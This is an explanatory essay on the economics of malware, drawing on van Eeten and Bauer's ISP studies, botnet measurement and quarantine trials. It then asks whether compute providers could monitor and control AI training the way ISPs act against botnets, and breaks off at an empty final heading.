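# Van Eeten and Bauer's economics of malware, and intermediaries as control points against AI misuse

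## Why do internet companies fight some malware and tolerate the rest?

The economics of malware is the study of how costs and benefits shape what people and firms do about malicious software. Malware includes viruses, spyware and other programs that enter a computer, usually covertly, to steal data, disrupt the machine or let someone else use it. Much of the harm comes from botnets, which are networks of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely, usually without the owners' knowledge, to send spam, host fake bank sites or flood a victim's website with traffic until it fails. In the late 2000s, estimates of the share of computers carrying malware ranged from about 5 percent to 20 percent.

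Campaigns to make owners secure their own machines helped, but not enough, so researchers turned to intermediaries. An intermediary is a firm whose service lies between a wrongdoer and the victim, such as an internet service provider (ISP), here meaning a firm that sells internet access to homes and organisations. An intermediary that can detect or stop abuse is a control point. Michel van Eeten of Delft University of Technology and Johannes Bauer of Michigan State University wrote *Economics of Malware* (2008) for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It was an early field study of what makes intermediaries act. The study did not cover AI, but firms that rent out the hardware for AI models, or run the models for users, now hold a comparable place between wrongdoer and victim.

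The central idea of the study is the externality, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. A home user who neglects security may never notice the infection, while strangers receive the spam. Even a well-informed firm tolerates some insecurity, because each extra unit of protection tends to cost more and help less. If the next unit costs c and brings a benefit of b to the firm and e to everyone else, the firm stops buying where b = c, since any further unit would cost it more than it saves. Society would gain if the firm carried on until b + e = c. A firm internalises the externality when it has to bear the costs it would otherwise impose on others and so takes them into account.

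In 2007, van Eeten and Bauer's team held 41 interviews with 57 professionals to find out which costs firms actually feel. The interviewees worked at ISPs, banks, software vendors, security companies, public bodies and other organizations, mainly in the United States and the Netherlands, with some in the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Australia. Van Eeten and Bauer acknowledge the study's limits. ISPs with decent security were probably more likely to agree to talk, and the team could cross-check only some of what interviewees said about their own conduct. Much of the data was confidential, so readers cannot trace figures to particular companies. The study's scope did not include policy recommendations.

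### What an infected customer costs an ISP

In the late 1990s, many ISPs considered virus protection the customer's responsibility and thought that scanning mail would invade the customer's privacy. Infected customers were already spreading viruses to other people, but the ISPs changed course only when the viruses raised their own costs. Broadband spread, viruses began to overload the ISPs' equipment, and scanning became cheaper than buying more capacity. Within a few years, most ISPs were scanning incoming mail and deleting what they judged malicious.

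By 2007, the security cost that ISP staff mentioned most was phone calls with customers. A medium-sized ISP put the average incoming support call at EUR 8 and an outgoing call, such as one telling a customer about an infection, at EUR 16. Other ISPs confirmed the range, and *Securing Cyberspace* (Bauer and van Eeten 2009), a conference paper on the same interviews, gives about $12 and $18. These are large sums in a business that competes on price. Van Eeten told the Dutch technology publication Computable that one or two calls a year wipe out an ISP's profit on a customer. Since infections lead to calls, ISPs have a reason to prevent infections. One ISP started including virus filters in its ordinary subscription after at most a tenth of its customers would pay for them. It never calculated the net effect, but expected to save money overall.

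Abuse notifications, which are messages telling a provider that one of its customers' machines or accounts is causing harm, add to its costs. Other ISPs and computer emergency teams send them, and many are automatic. Trained staff have to investigate each one and decide what to do. One medium-sized ISP estimated that abuse handling and security-related support together took 1 to 2 percent of its revenue.

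An ISP could save that money by ignoring the messages and calling nobody, and some do. Blacklisting is mainly what deters the rest. It means refusing mail or traffic from listed internet addresses, which can cut off a provider's innocent customers too. Volunteers and non-profit groups such as Spamhaus run most of the lists. At one medium-sized ISP, fraudsters opened more than a thousand email accounts and started sending spam. Blacklist operators listed the ISP's outgoing mail servers, ordinary customers found that their mail no longer arrived, and the call centre took 30,000 calls. At EUR 8 each, the calls alone would have cost about EUR 240,000, though van Eeten and Bauer do not calculate this total.

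The ISP then spent millions on monitoring equipment, changed how new customers set up mail accounts, and blocked port 25, which infected home computers can use to send mail straight to the outside world. Blocking the port cost nothing, but the security staff had needed years to get approval because the business units did not want to inconvenience their clients.

The effect of blacklisting on an ISP depends on what is listed. Listing a single customer's address has "exactly zero impact on the ISP", one security expert said, and such entries lapse anyway as spammers move to other machines. ISPs usually respond when a range of their addresses or their mail servers are listed. Blacklist operators list a whole network only when the provider shelters spammers. Critics object to wrong entries, harm to bystanders and what they see as vigilantism, but blacklisting can put some pressure on ISPs even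 where law enforcement has little reach. An interviewee recalled a Ukrainian ISP that suddenly began to answer abuse reports, and guessed that blacklisting had hurt its business.

Reputation seems to matter less. Banks had asked one ISP for "clean pipes", though no one was sure what that meant. Home users mostly choose on price and can hardly tell a secure provider from an insecure one. Reciprocity among security staff seems to matter more, and every ISP interviewee brought it up. They know their counterparts at other companies and rely on these personal contacts to get attacks stopped quickly. An ISP that ignores requests will have its own ignored, and other networks may start discarding its traffic. One interviewee said, "What enforces security on a service provider is threats from other service providers." Well-connected ISPs also get more time to fix a problem before a serious blacklisting.

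Interviewees rarely mentioned the cost of network capacity, which had changed ISPs' minds about email viruses. Several said they had capacity to spare. An expert on internet traffic thought this was "the fallacy of the near", because security staff see the abuse desk's budget while someone else in the company pays for the cables and servers. If he is right, malware cost ISPs more than they realised, but the extra cost gave them no reason to fight malware because nobody attributed it to malware.

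ISPs fight some malware and tolerate the rest mostly because all these pressures depend on someone noticing the malware. Spam and traffic floods are visible on the network and bring complaints and blacklisting, but no one alerts the ISP to spyware, which sits on the customer's computer collecting data.

### What holds ISPs back

Security measures cost money immediately, and the savings are hard to estimate. Few ISPs calculated them formally. Most managers used rough figures, and some had grown wary after buying "magic boxes" that were supposed to solve everything. Some measures were cheap, though. One example was quarantine, which restricts an infected customer's connection, often to a few repair sites (a "walled garden"), until the machine is clean. One security officer said his ISP's walled garden took "a server or two" and his own time to set up, and it saved money because customers called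 less often.

Automation can reduce costs further. The Internet Governance Project's *ISP Security Performance and the Cost of Botnet Mitigation* (2011) argues that cheaper support and abuse handling let an ISP contact, quarantine and help more customers. This works only if customers can leave quarantine once their machines are clean. An ISP that can only shut off the whole connection will wait for a much worse infection before it acts. But automation does not eliminate support calls. One system van Eeten and Bauer heard about listed 2,500 customer addresses a day with some security problem. A security officer at a large ISP estimated that quarantining every infected machine would affect tens of thousands of customers at any one time, and said the business side would never accept the support costs.

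Legal uncertainty also discouraged companies from acting against malware, chiefly in Europe. European Union law protects a firm that acts as a "mere conduit" for other people's data, and some interviewees feared that closer monitoring could expose them to liability. Others said privacy rules constrained them more, because their lawyers thought an IP address might count as personal data. One ISP therefore relied on incoming complaints to learn what was happening on its network. Some legal experts considered these fears groundless, but a cautious legal department restrains security staff even if it has misread the law.

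ISPs also feared losing customers, who are expensive to replace. Some did not advertise that they isolated infected machines, in case it put people off signing up.

### The House of Lords' claim, and the question of scale

In August 2007 the UK House of Lords Science and Technology Committee reported that ISPs could easily disconnect infected machines but that "there is no incentive for them to do so". It also saw a disincentive, because disconnected customers would ring the helpline. Out-Law, the law firm Pinsent Masons' news service, reported that the committee wanted ISPs to lose their "mere conduit" immunity once they had detected or been told that machines on their network were sending spam or infected code. The government rejected many of the recommendations, according to the follow-up to the committee's *Personal Internet Security*.

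Van Eeten and Bauer think the committee was wrong about incentives. Every ISP they interviewed filtered or suspended infected customers' connections to some degree, even though the market was competitive and no regulation required it. In a 2006 survey by the EU's network security agency, 75 percent of ISPs reported that they quarantined infected machines. The committee itself had heard evidence from an ISP that disconnected infected customers and then helped them back online. Unless all these firms were acting irrationally, they had a reason to deal with their customers' infections.

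This shows that ISPs have some incentive to fight malware, but that incentive may well be too weak. The survey doesn't show how many machines the ISPs quarantined, and the interviewed ISPs may have been better than average. The committee was also right that support calls discourage disconnection. Because of these EUR 8 calls, ISPs have a reason to prevent infections but also a reason not to look for them.

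Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) report in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* that one large ISP, with over four million customers, told them it contacted around 50 customers a day and suspended those who did not fix the problem. They put this at around 1,000 contacts a month and compared it with infection rates of 5 percent, which security researchers typically estimated, and a cautious 1 percent. The last two columns below extend their arithmetic, assuming one infected machine per customer and EUR 16 per outgoing call.

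| Infection rate | Infected machines | Share reached by 1,000 contacts | Cost of calling every owner once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 40,000 | 2.5% | EUR 640,000 |
| 5% | 200,000 | 0.5% | EUR 3.2 million |

One round of calls would cost only EUR 0.16 or EUR 0.80 per subscriber across all four million, but it would not solve the problem. Some customers would call back, costing the ISP another EUR 8 each time. Many machines would stay infected, since one interviewee thought that antivirus products missed 85 to 90 percent of malware, and others would pick up new infections. If the ISP made all of its 1,000 monthly contacts by phone, it was spending about EUR 16,000 a month on them. Van Eeten and Bauer judged that efforts of this size did reduce an ISP's own problems with complaints and blacklisting. Beyond that level, most of the benefit of further calls goes to people other than the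 ISP.

The low shares fit what interviewees said. Most thought only a small percentage of infected machines ever appeared in abuse notifications, and one spoke of "the two percent rule". A security expert said an ISP that contacted fewer than a tenth of its customers each month was effectively doing nothing. Still, the table applies general infection rates to a single company. Van Eeten and colleagues later counted infected machines ISP by ISP.

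### Who ends up paying

Van Eeten and Bauer sort the outcomes into three situations. In one, an organisation judges its risks correctly, pays for its own protection and suffers its own losses. The losses may be heavy, but nobody else bears them, so there is no externality. This situation is rare on a network where almost everyone is connected to everyone else.

More often, the party that bears a cost did not cause it but can manage it. Banks that refund online fraud are the clearest case. US law has made them liable since 1978 unless they can prove a customer's claim false, and in many other countries they have adopted voluntary codes with similar effect. A bank cannot secure its customers' computers, so it designs its service assuming they are infected. It can choose between more security and more refunds. Two interviewees estimated that an online transaction costs a bank around a hundredth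 of an offline one. A safeguard that drives customers back to the branch can therefore cost more than the fraud it prevents, so banks aim to keep fraud at an acceptable level instead of eliminating it. Van Eeten and Bauer argue that if banks refund all fraud losses, the resulting level of security may be close to the best for society. But they note that some researchers suspect banks refuse many claims, and that a refund seldom covers the years a victim may spend repairing a credit record.

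In the remaining situation, which is the most damaging, the cost falls on someone who cannot influence it or on society at large. An online shop that buys protection against botnet attacks can do nothing about the infected home computers behind them, so it treats the expense as a cost of doing business. This category also includes the cost of police work and the trade that never happens because people distrust the internet. ISPs take some of their customers' externalities out of the category, since they can quarantine a machine or block port 25, but the infections they never deal with remain in it.

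This distinction matters for policy because a rule can move a cost without reducing it. Suppose a fraud costs a customer EUR 100. If the bank has to refund it, the bank bears the loss instead, but society is still EUR 100 worse off. If the refund rule leads the bank to add a EUR 20 check that prevents the fraud, society saves EUR 80. Van Eeten and Bauer point out that liability rules mostly move costs, and help only when the cost falls on someone who can reduce it cheaply. They cite the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, who found that British banks were less liable for disputed cash machine withdrawals than American banks but spent more on security, because they spent it to show due diligence rather than to reduce risk.

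Van Eeten and Bauer reject the idea of treating malware like pollution and charging whoever emits it. A factory profits from the production that causes its pollution, so a charge equal to the damage gives it a reason to produce less. But the profits from malware go to criminals outside the security market, whom such a charge cannot reach. They infer that the industry as a whole, or the public, should bear part of the cost, as the public already does by paying for law enforcement. In the 2010 paper, van Eeten and colleagues add that ISPs are not the source of the externality, and that their ability to reduce botnets does not by itself mean they should be required to do so.

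The objection is sound for criminals but weaker for home users who save money and effort by leaving their machines unprotected, and for cut-price ISPs that save money by never answering complaints. Like the factory, both gain a little from a practice that harms others, and a charge could change what they do.

### Feedback that is too weak

Van Eeten and Bauer reached a less gloomy conclusion than the attack statistics of the time might suggest. Every kind of firm they studied bore at least some of the harm that its security decisions caused to others. Most incentives favoured security, but in many cases they were too weak, or affected too small a part of the problem, to change what firms did.

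Registrars, the firms that sell domain names, followed the same pattern. Investigating one malware complaint can take a registrar's staff several hours, and the profit margin on a domain name is tiny, so a registrar has little reason to investigate on its own. Outside pressure changed this in several cases. Some registrars popular with operators of fake bank sites at first ignored requests to suspend the addresses, then learned to act quickly. When the security company McAfee announced that it suspected over 10 percent of .tk addresses of malicious activity, the .tk registrar began scanning its sites for malware. Criminals tended to move to slower registrars, so the internet as a whole gained less than each registrar did.

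Bauer and van Eeten describe this as a collective action problem in the conference paper that preceded their journal article *Cybersecurity* (2009). Everyone is worse off when each firm decides alone, because the firm that pays for a measure gets only part of its benefit. ISPs had partly avoided this problem because they deal with one another repeatedly and can punish an ISP that behaves badly. An ISP's customer has no such relationship with the stranger who receives the spam.

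Although recommendations were outside their brief, van Eeten and Bauer ended the 2008 study with general advice to strengthen existing feedback and create more where possible. A government that does this need not decide how much security is enough, because each firm still makes its own choice but bears more of the consequences. One example of feedback created by lawmakers comes from their interviews with large organisations. Many US states require firms to disclose security breaches, and disclosure hurts a firm even without a fine. In one study they cite, firms that announced a breach lost on average 2.1 percent of their market value within two days. Some experts expected the effect to fade as such announcements became routine.

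## Are ISPs the right place to stop botnets, and did it work?

The 2007 interviews showed what pushes ISPs to act, but not how many infected machines were on their networks. In 2010, van Eeten and colleagues used spam data to test two assumptions behind the focus on ISPs. The first was that most infected machines are on ISPs' networks rather than those of hosting firms, universities and other organisations. The second was that these ISPs are mainly established firms that a government can reach, rather than thousands of small, short-lived ones.

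### What a spam trap can count

A spam trap is an internet domain whose email addresses nobody has ever published or used, so almost everything it receives is spam. Between 2005 and 2008, the trap in this study received 63 billion messages from about 138 million IP addresses, the numbers that identify connections to the internet. At the time, botnets were estimated to send 80 to 90 percent of all spam, so an address that sent spam very likely had at least one infected machine behind it. The team looked up which network each address belonged to when the message arrived, then matched the networks by hand to 200 ISPs, which together held most of the market in 40 countries.

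Counting addresses is an unreliable way to count infected machines, though. Computers in a home or office often share one address, so 30 infected machines can look like one. Many ISPs also change their customers' addresses regularly, so one machine can be counted many times in a month. Sharing makes the count too low and changing addresses makes it too high, but the errors don't cancel out evenly because ISPs manage addresses differently. The logs of Conficker, a botnet of Windows computers, contained 120 million addresses for 2013. A year or so later, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, put the number of machines still infected at just under a million.

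Blocking port 25 causes another error, because infected machines behind the block can no longer reach the spam trap directly. In several cases, spam dropped when an ISP introduced the block but returned to its old level within about a month, as the bots switched to the ISP's own mail servers. Where spam stayed low, the ISP appeared to have fewer infected machines than it did.

Van Eeten and colleagues repeated their analyses with daily address counts and with spam volume. An address shared by many machines should send a lot of spam, while a machine that keeps changing addresses should send little from each. The results were mostly the same, so the comparisons between ISPs are more reliable than any absolute number of infections.

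### Few ISPs, and large differences between them

Both assumptions held. The 200 ISPs had 63 to 69 percent of the spam-sending addresses worldwide, and 77 to 82 percent of those in their own 40 countries. In 2008, ten ISPs had around 30 percent of the world total and fifty had over half, while the other 150 added only 8 percentage points. Estimates of the number of ISPs worldwide ranged from 4,000 to 100,000, so these were surprisingly few firms to deal with.

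The share ranged from over 96 percent in Israel, Turkey and Italy to about 42 percent in Canada, which has a large hosting industry. Van Eeten and colleagues also warn that other kinds of abuse may follow a different pattern, since criminals who need a server can seek out the few hosts willing to shelter them.

ISPs of similar size differed about a hundredfold in their number of spam-sending addresses. Even within the United States or Germany, the gap was at least tenfold. ISPs in the same country face the same laws and much the same market, so van Eeten and colleagues conclude that they have considerable freedom to decide how hard they fight botnets. The differences also lasted. The same 28 ISPs were among the 50 worst per subscriber in all four years. In *Economics of fighting botnets* (2015), Asghari, van Eeten and Bauer again found very different infection levels among ISPs in the same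 country and market.

The hundredfold figure probably overstates this freedom. Part of the gap comes from how ISPs assign addresses and whether they block port 25. Part may come from the customers, since infections were more common in countries with more pirated software. Some ISPs may also have attracted more careful customers than others. Still, these effects would have to be very large to account for a tenfold gap between similar ISPs in one country.

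Large ISPs had slightly fewer spam sources per subscriber than small ones, though the relationship is weak (a rank correlation of -0.17, where 0 would mean no relationship and -1 a perfect inverse one). Van Eeten and colleagues suggest that size forces large ISPs to automate their abuse handling. Some researchers had argued that very large ISPs would perform worst because they were "too big to block", meaning that other networks could not realistically refuse their traffic and so blacklisting was little threat to them. Large ISPs may well be immune to blocking, but on average this did not make them worse. Van Eeten and colleagues think industry insiders blame large ISPs because they keep seeing the same names on lists of the worst networks. Those lists rank ISPs by total infections, so an ISP with 10 million customers and 1 percent of them infected will always be above one with 100,000 customers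 and 5 percent infected.

ISPs that earned less per customer did no worse either, although revenue figures were available for only about a quarter of the observations.

### Weak evidence on government policy

The effect of government policy is much harder to determine. Van Eeten and colleagues had no direct measure of each government's action against botnets, so they used membership of the London Action Plan, an international anti-spam network, as a sign of commitment. In a simple comparison, ISPs in member countries had fewer spam sources per subscriber. Membership was also associated with fewer total sources in a model that accounted for ISP size, piracy and education. In a model of sources per subscriber, however, the coefficient for membership was positive, which taken at face value links membership to more infections.

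The change of sign matters less than it seems to, because that model lets the effect of membership depend on a country's education and piracy levels. The membership coefficient on its own describes a hypothetical country with no education and no piracy. Van Eeten and colleagues do not add up the terms, but at the sample's average education and piracy levels they come to about +0.02, on a scale that runs from 0 to a little over 1, so membership makes almost no difference in an average country. Another model followed each ISP over time and had to leave membership out because it did not change during the four years. Even a consistent result would have been open to doubt, because governments that join such networks probably differ from others in many ways.

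Asghari (2016), in *Cybersecurity via Intermediaries*, is more positive about regulators. His dissertation covers ISPs in sixty countries, using two datasets of about 150 million and 300 million addresses. He too found that most infected machines were at established ISPs and that large ISPs had lower infection rates. He concluded that ISPs put more effort into fighting botnets where regulators were involved, but his evidence also comes from comparing countries, so the same doubt applies.

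### Should ISPs be liable?

Ross Anderson and colleagues had proposed a stronger measure in 2008. As van Eeten and colleagues summarise it, ISPs rather than consumers would be liable for consumers' infected machines. An ISP that did not respond promptly to a request to remove an infected machine would also owe statutory damages (sums set in advance by law).

The argument for this is that the ISP can identify the customer, contact them and restrict the connection. Fixed damages would also make a claim easier to prove, because the victim would only have to show that the ISP received a request and responded too slowly. Otherwise, the victim of a traffic flood from thousands of machines on hundreds of networks could hardly show which ISP caused which part of the loss. Difficulties like this made leading legal scholars sceptical of liability rules. However, fixed damages would not address infections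 that nobody reports, which interviewees in 2007 thought were the great majority.

None of this answers van Eeten and colleagues' objection that being able to act does not create a duty to act. But if a firm does act, others can cover the cost. In Germany, ISPs told customers about infections and sent them to a national advisory centre, which ran a call centre. The government partly funded the advisory centre, so taxpayers covered part of the cost of support calls. Making ISPs liable becomes more attractive if they still do too little with that kind of help.

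### National centres and an abandoned botnet

Germany's centre was one of several, and researchers could test them using Conficker, a botnet that began spreading in November 2008. Within months, a group of companies and researchers took control of most of the internet domains that infected machines contacted for instructions. This cut off the criminals and gave the defenders a log of every machine that kept trying to connect.

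Asghari and colleagues used almost six years of these logs to compare how fast infections grew, peaked and declined in 62 countries. The OECD had listed six countries with national anti-botnet initiatives in 2011: Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. These initiatives typically collect data on infections, pass it on to ISPs and help owners clean their machines. The initiatives had no visible effect on Conficker. A country's level of computer and telecoms development and its use of unlicensed software explained much more of the variation between countries. Infected machines seemed to disappear even more slowly than people were replacing their Windows XP computers.

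Conficker is especially useful for a study like this because its operators abandoned it, so its decline mostly reflects cleanup. The size of a live botnet also depends on what the criminals running it do.

But abandonment also removed the ISPs' reasons to act. An idle machine sends no spam, so it brings no complaints or blacklisting, and Asghari and colleagues think some ISPs judged the threat too small to act on. Timing also blurs the comparison, because Germany's centre opened in 2010 and its staff said much of the country's response to Conficker came before that. Countries like Finland blur it too. Finland was not on the list, but its main ISPs, regulator and national computer emergency team had notified infected customers since 2005, and its infection rates were consistently low.

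Conficker is therefore a fair test of whether national centres can clean up infections that ISPs have little reason of their own to pursue, and the centres failed it. Those infections were not harmless, since some of the same machines were also in another botnet, GameoverZeus. But the centres' failure does little to show what ISPs can do about a botnet that is causing them trouble.

### A randomised trial of quarantine

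Mirai, one such botnet, spread in 2016 through internet-connected cameras, video recorders, routers and similar devices, and its code leaked the same year. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (2019), Çetin, Gañán and colleagues found that over 87 percent of infected addresses were on consumer broadband networks. They then ran a randomised trial with a European ISP that had several million customers.

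The ISP received a daily list of infected addresses. It quarantined one group of customers and emailed them. They could reach only 41 websites, including banks and cleanup tools, and saw a page explaining the problem when they tried to browse elsewhere. A second group got only the email, and a third heard nothing for 14 days. The team counted a device as clean if it disappeared from three sources of infection data within 14 days and did not reappear for another 21.

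| Treatment | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected | Contacted the help desk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quarantine and email | 40 | 92% | 26 hours | 53% |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours | 8% |
| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours | no figure |

Quarantine worked, but most of the 92 percent of quarantined customers who recovered would have done so anyway. Restarting a device removes Mirai, which probably explains much of the 74 percent recovery rate among customers who received no notice. The gain from quarantine was 18 percentage points, or about seven customers in a group of 40. Email alone made no detectable difference, although a trial this small could have missed a modest effect. An earlier study by Çetin, Altena and colleagues covered 1,736 quarantine actions but had no control group, so it could not separate the effect of quarantine from natural recovery.

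The cleanup also lasted longer than expected. Of 97 customers whom the ISP had quarantined before the trial, only five reappeared in the infection data over the following five months. The researchers found no satisfactory explanation for this, since vulnerable devices in the laboratory caught Mirai again within minutes of going back online. About a third of quarantined customers ran a virus scanner on their computer, which doesn't clean an infected camera, but around 40 percent disconnected a device.

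An ISP might still prefer email because of help desk costs. If each help desk contact cost the EUR 8 that an ISP quoted in 2007, quarantining 100 customers would cost about EUR 420 in calls, or roughly EUR 23 for each device that would not have recovered by itself. These estimates exclude the cost of the abuse desk and of losing customers. The ISP studied did not quarantine business customers or customers of its cheaper brand. The list it relied on contained only about a tenth of the infected addresses that the researchers could see on its network, so most infections never entered the process.

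Çetin and colleagues note that only a fraction of ISPs have walled gardens, and they blame weak incentives. They write that overcoming these might require governments to make ISPs liable. Van Eeten was a co-author, so he had moved some way towards the proposal he questioned in 2010.

### Aisuru inside US ISPs

Botnets of this kind have since grown much larger. In October 2025, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Aisuru, a botnet built on Mirai's leaked code, had infected an estimated 300,000 devices. It produced a brief flood of 29.6 terabits per second, nearly 50 times Mirai's record attack on the same news site in 2016. In the logs of another attack that week, 11 of the 20 largest sources of traffic were US ISPs. Of these, AT&T's customers sent the most, followed by those of Charter, Comcast, T-Mobile and Verizon. These are large, well-known firms, much like the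 ones that dominated the spam data almost two decades earlier.

The costs to ISPs have changed, though. In 2007, interviewees rarely mentioned network capacity. Dobbins (2025), in *ASERT Threat Summary*, describes outgoing floods of over 1 terabit per second that disrupted several ISPs' own networks and knocked out parts of their routers. Dobbins works for Netscout, which sells protection against such attacks, and Comcast told KrebsOnSecurity that its network was coping. But if he is right, some ISPs now bear a cost of infections that used to fall mostly on the victims.

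This gives ISPs a reason to stop the floods, but not necessarily to clean the devices. An ISP can filter the outgoing traffic and leave the camera infected and available for other crimes. Later that month, KrebsOnSecurity reported that Aisuru's operators had started renting out infected devices as residential proxies, which make a stranger's traffic look as if it comes from an ordinary home. ISPs are less likely to act against this because it is less noticeable than flooding.

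Small ISPs struggle even when they want to act. In *ISP Operators AISURU/Kimwolf botnet*, Smith (2026) asked a network operators' mailing list in January 2026 for help with customers whose devices, many of them cheap TV boxes, were infected by Aisuru and a related botnet, Kimwolf. One operator said customers replied that they had bought the box from Walmart or Amazon, or suspected the ISP of trying to sell them cable television. Another had traced an infection to a customer's home but could not tell which device it was, and considered cleanup a "non-starter". His main worry was the reputation of his ISP's addresses, because large email providers were temporarily blocking them, much as blacklists had in 2007, and customers were calling to complain.

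The operators disagreed about whether they could find the infected devices. Dobbins writes that Aisuru's attack traffic carries its real source address, so an ISP can trace it to a subscriber. Beckman (2026) told the list that an infected device's traffic looks like ordinary web use. Both can be right, because an ISP with the right monitoring equipment can easily trace a flood, while a small ISP without it may see nothing unusual. They also argued about responsibility. Beckman compared an ISP to a taxi driver, who is not to blame if a passenger gets food poisoning at a restaurant. Another operator answered that the ISP is harmed and should therefore solve the problem.

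Other parties have targeted the servers that control the botnets. FastNetMon's *End may be near for Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets* (2026) cites a report by researchers at the network operator Lumen that null-routing, which discards all traffic to an address, had cut off more than 550 of these servers in four months. In March 2026, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), authorities in the United States, Canada and Germany dismantled the infrastructure of Aisuru, Kimwolf and two other botnets, which together had infected more than three million devices. But the devices remain vulnerable. When police shut down a rival botnet in August 2025, Aisuru's operators and others quickly took over its devices. By March 2026, several newer botnets were already copying Kimwolf's methods, and that August, Poireault's *New Mirai-Based Linux Botnet 'Evooo1Bot' Turns Victims Into Proxies* (2026) described another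 descendant of Mirai.

### Five conditions for a useful control point

None of these studies sets out in general terms what makes an intermediary a useful control point. Read together, they suggest five conditions:

1. Abuse is concentrated in a few providers. Otherwise a regulator has to find and persuade thousands of firms, and each of them can leave the work to the others.
2. The law or other providers can reach them. An established ISP has to answer its regulator and needs other networks to accept its traffic. A provider that makes its living by sheltering criminals may be able to ignore both.
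3. They can see the abuse and stop it. ISPs can do this fairly well with spam and floods, but much less well with proxies, and a small ISP may lack the equipment for either.
4. They bear enough of the cost to act. Blacklisting, congestion or liability can raise the cost of doing nothing, and public support can lower the cost of helping customers. Otherwise, a provider has little reason to continue once its own problems are under control.
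5. Abusers cannot easily move elsewhere. An infected camera stays on its owner's connection, so a criminal cannot take it to a more tolerant ISP and has to infect another device instead. A criminal who rents a server can simply rent the next one from someone else.

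## Can compute providers do for AI misuse what ISPs do for botnets?

Training an advanced AI model takes thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks or months. Many AI developers rent these chips from firms called compute providers ("compute" means processing power). These firms control the machines, so they can cut off a customer much as an ISP can disconnect a subscriber.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed four roles for compute providers in AI regulation. Providers would protect models from theft, keep records of who uses how much hardware, verify customers' identities and what they say they are running, and enforce the rules by limiting or refusing access. If the law required a developer to notify the government before a very large training run, the provider could ask for proof of the notification before granting access to the chips,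 check that the customer's usage matches what it declared, and slow or stop the work if it doesn't.

Heim and colleagues cite three precedents: airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding; banks, which have to act against money laundering; and telecoms companies, which some governments require to retain data about customers' activities. They cite no study of botnets and nothing by van Eeten or Bauer. They use "intermediary" to mean a firm between a regulator and an AI developer, whereas van Eeten and Bauer's ISPs sit between a wrongdoer and a victim. Compute providers could act unprompted, as the ISPs interviewed in 2007 did, by enforcing their own terms of service, but most of Heim and colleagues' proposals depend on a government first writing rules for AI developers.

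A year earlier, Egan and Heim (2023) had made a narrower proposal in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They wanted the US government to impose a know-your-customer rule, which would require providers to verify who their customers are, before or while serving them, if those customers use more than a set amount of compute. Providers would also have to keep records and report customers who matched a high-risk profile. US export controls restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, but Chinese firms could still rent the same chips over the internet. Egan and Heim saw an advantage in renting, because a provider can end a rental at any time, while a seller cannot recall an exported chip.

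### What a provider can see

To bill its customers, a provider has to know how many chips each one rents and for how long. Multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the rental time and the share of that speed used gives an estimate of the compute consumed. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a training run. Heim and colleagues estimate that reaching it would take around 60,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days, at 34 percent of their top speed. Few rent that much, so a provider could ignore nearly all its customers.

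A provider can often tell the type of work too. Training keeps the chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with heavy traffic between machines and little to the outside world. Running a finished model (inference) usually produces a more variable load. Staff at six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collected such data to improve their services.

| Information | What it can reveal | Can a customer disguise it? |
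| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, payment details, login location | Who the customer is | Much of it |
| Chips rented and hours used | The most compute the customer could have used | Hardly at all |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Training or inference, and roughly how much | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Code, data and the model itself | What the model is and what it is for | The provider normally cannot see these |

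Software trained on such signals has told ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers mostly produced the test data themselves, under tidier conditions than a real data centre. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if mistakes go to a regulator. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, ten of which it should report, and the software is wrong 5 percent of the time in either direction. The software would catch nine or ten of those and wrongly flag about 50 others. A flag like that could justify asking the customer questions, but not cutting off their service.

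A customer might also split a training run between providers to stay under the threshold, as money launderers split up deposits. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard for the next generation of models, because each generation usually needs about ten times the compute of the last. A run of 10^27 operations would need more than ten providers to keep each below 10^26. But a run only slightly over the threshold could be split between two, and better training methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. The threshold would therefore need regular revision, and providers would have to share information about customers without breaching competition law.

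### Training a model and using one

Large training runs meet several of the five conditions that the botnet studies suggest for a useful control point. They meet the first, concentration, because few firms can host them. In the law journal article *Compute Monitoring*, Lu (2025) names Amazon, Microsoft and Google as the dominant cloud companies, and Heim and colleagues say that there are far fewer providers able to support the most advanced models than there are banks. However, the spam data showed where the abuse was, and a cloud company's size shows only where the hardware is, so misuse could still be concentrated among small providers.

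Governments can also reach the large providers, which own expensive data centres and depend on a chip supply chain that the United States and its allies largely control. Oversight is harder when an AI developer is its own provider, like Google, or has close financial ties to one, as OpenAI does with Microsoft and Anthropic does with Amazon. Heim and colleagues warn that developer and provider then have unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports, since both profit from rapid progress. They suggest outside inspections, a whistleblower scheme and possibly licences for providers. ISPs had reasons to overlook infections but no comparable stake in what the infected machines were doing.

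A compute provider can see that a large training run is happening and how big it is, and can stop it. But even at that scale, the provider cannot tell whether the model will be dangerous, because a harmless model of the same size may look much the same from outside.

Harmful use of a finished model is much harder to spot. An ISP could recognise spam and traffic floods by their effect on its network, but writing a thousand fraudulent emails takes the same chips, and about as much computing, as writing a thousand honest ones. Misuse may need only a few machines, and an abuser can run a downloaded open-weight model on them. Providers can probably recognise large-scale inference and estimate how many copies of a model are running, but they can't learn from this what the copies are doing. They can close an account, but Heim and colleagues say they cannot currently block a particular model without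 looking at the customer's code or data.

Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme, and Heim and colleagues say their approach works best for large-scale training and deployment. Lu adds that some potentially harmful models need little compute even to train. So these proposals could help a government supervise the development of the most capable models, but would do little about someone misusing an ordinary one.

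### Customers who choose their provider

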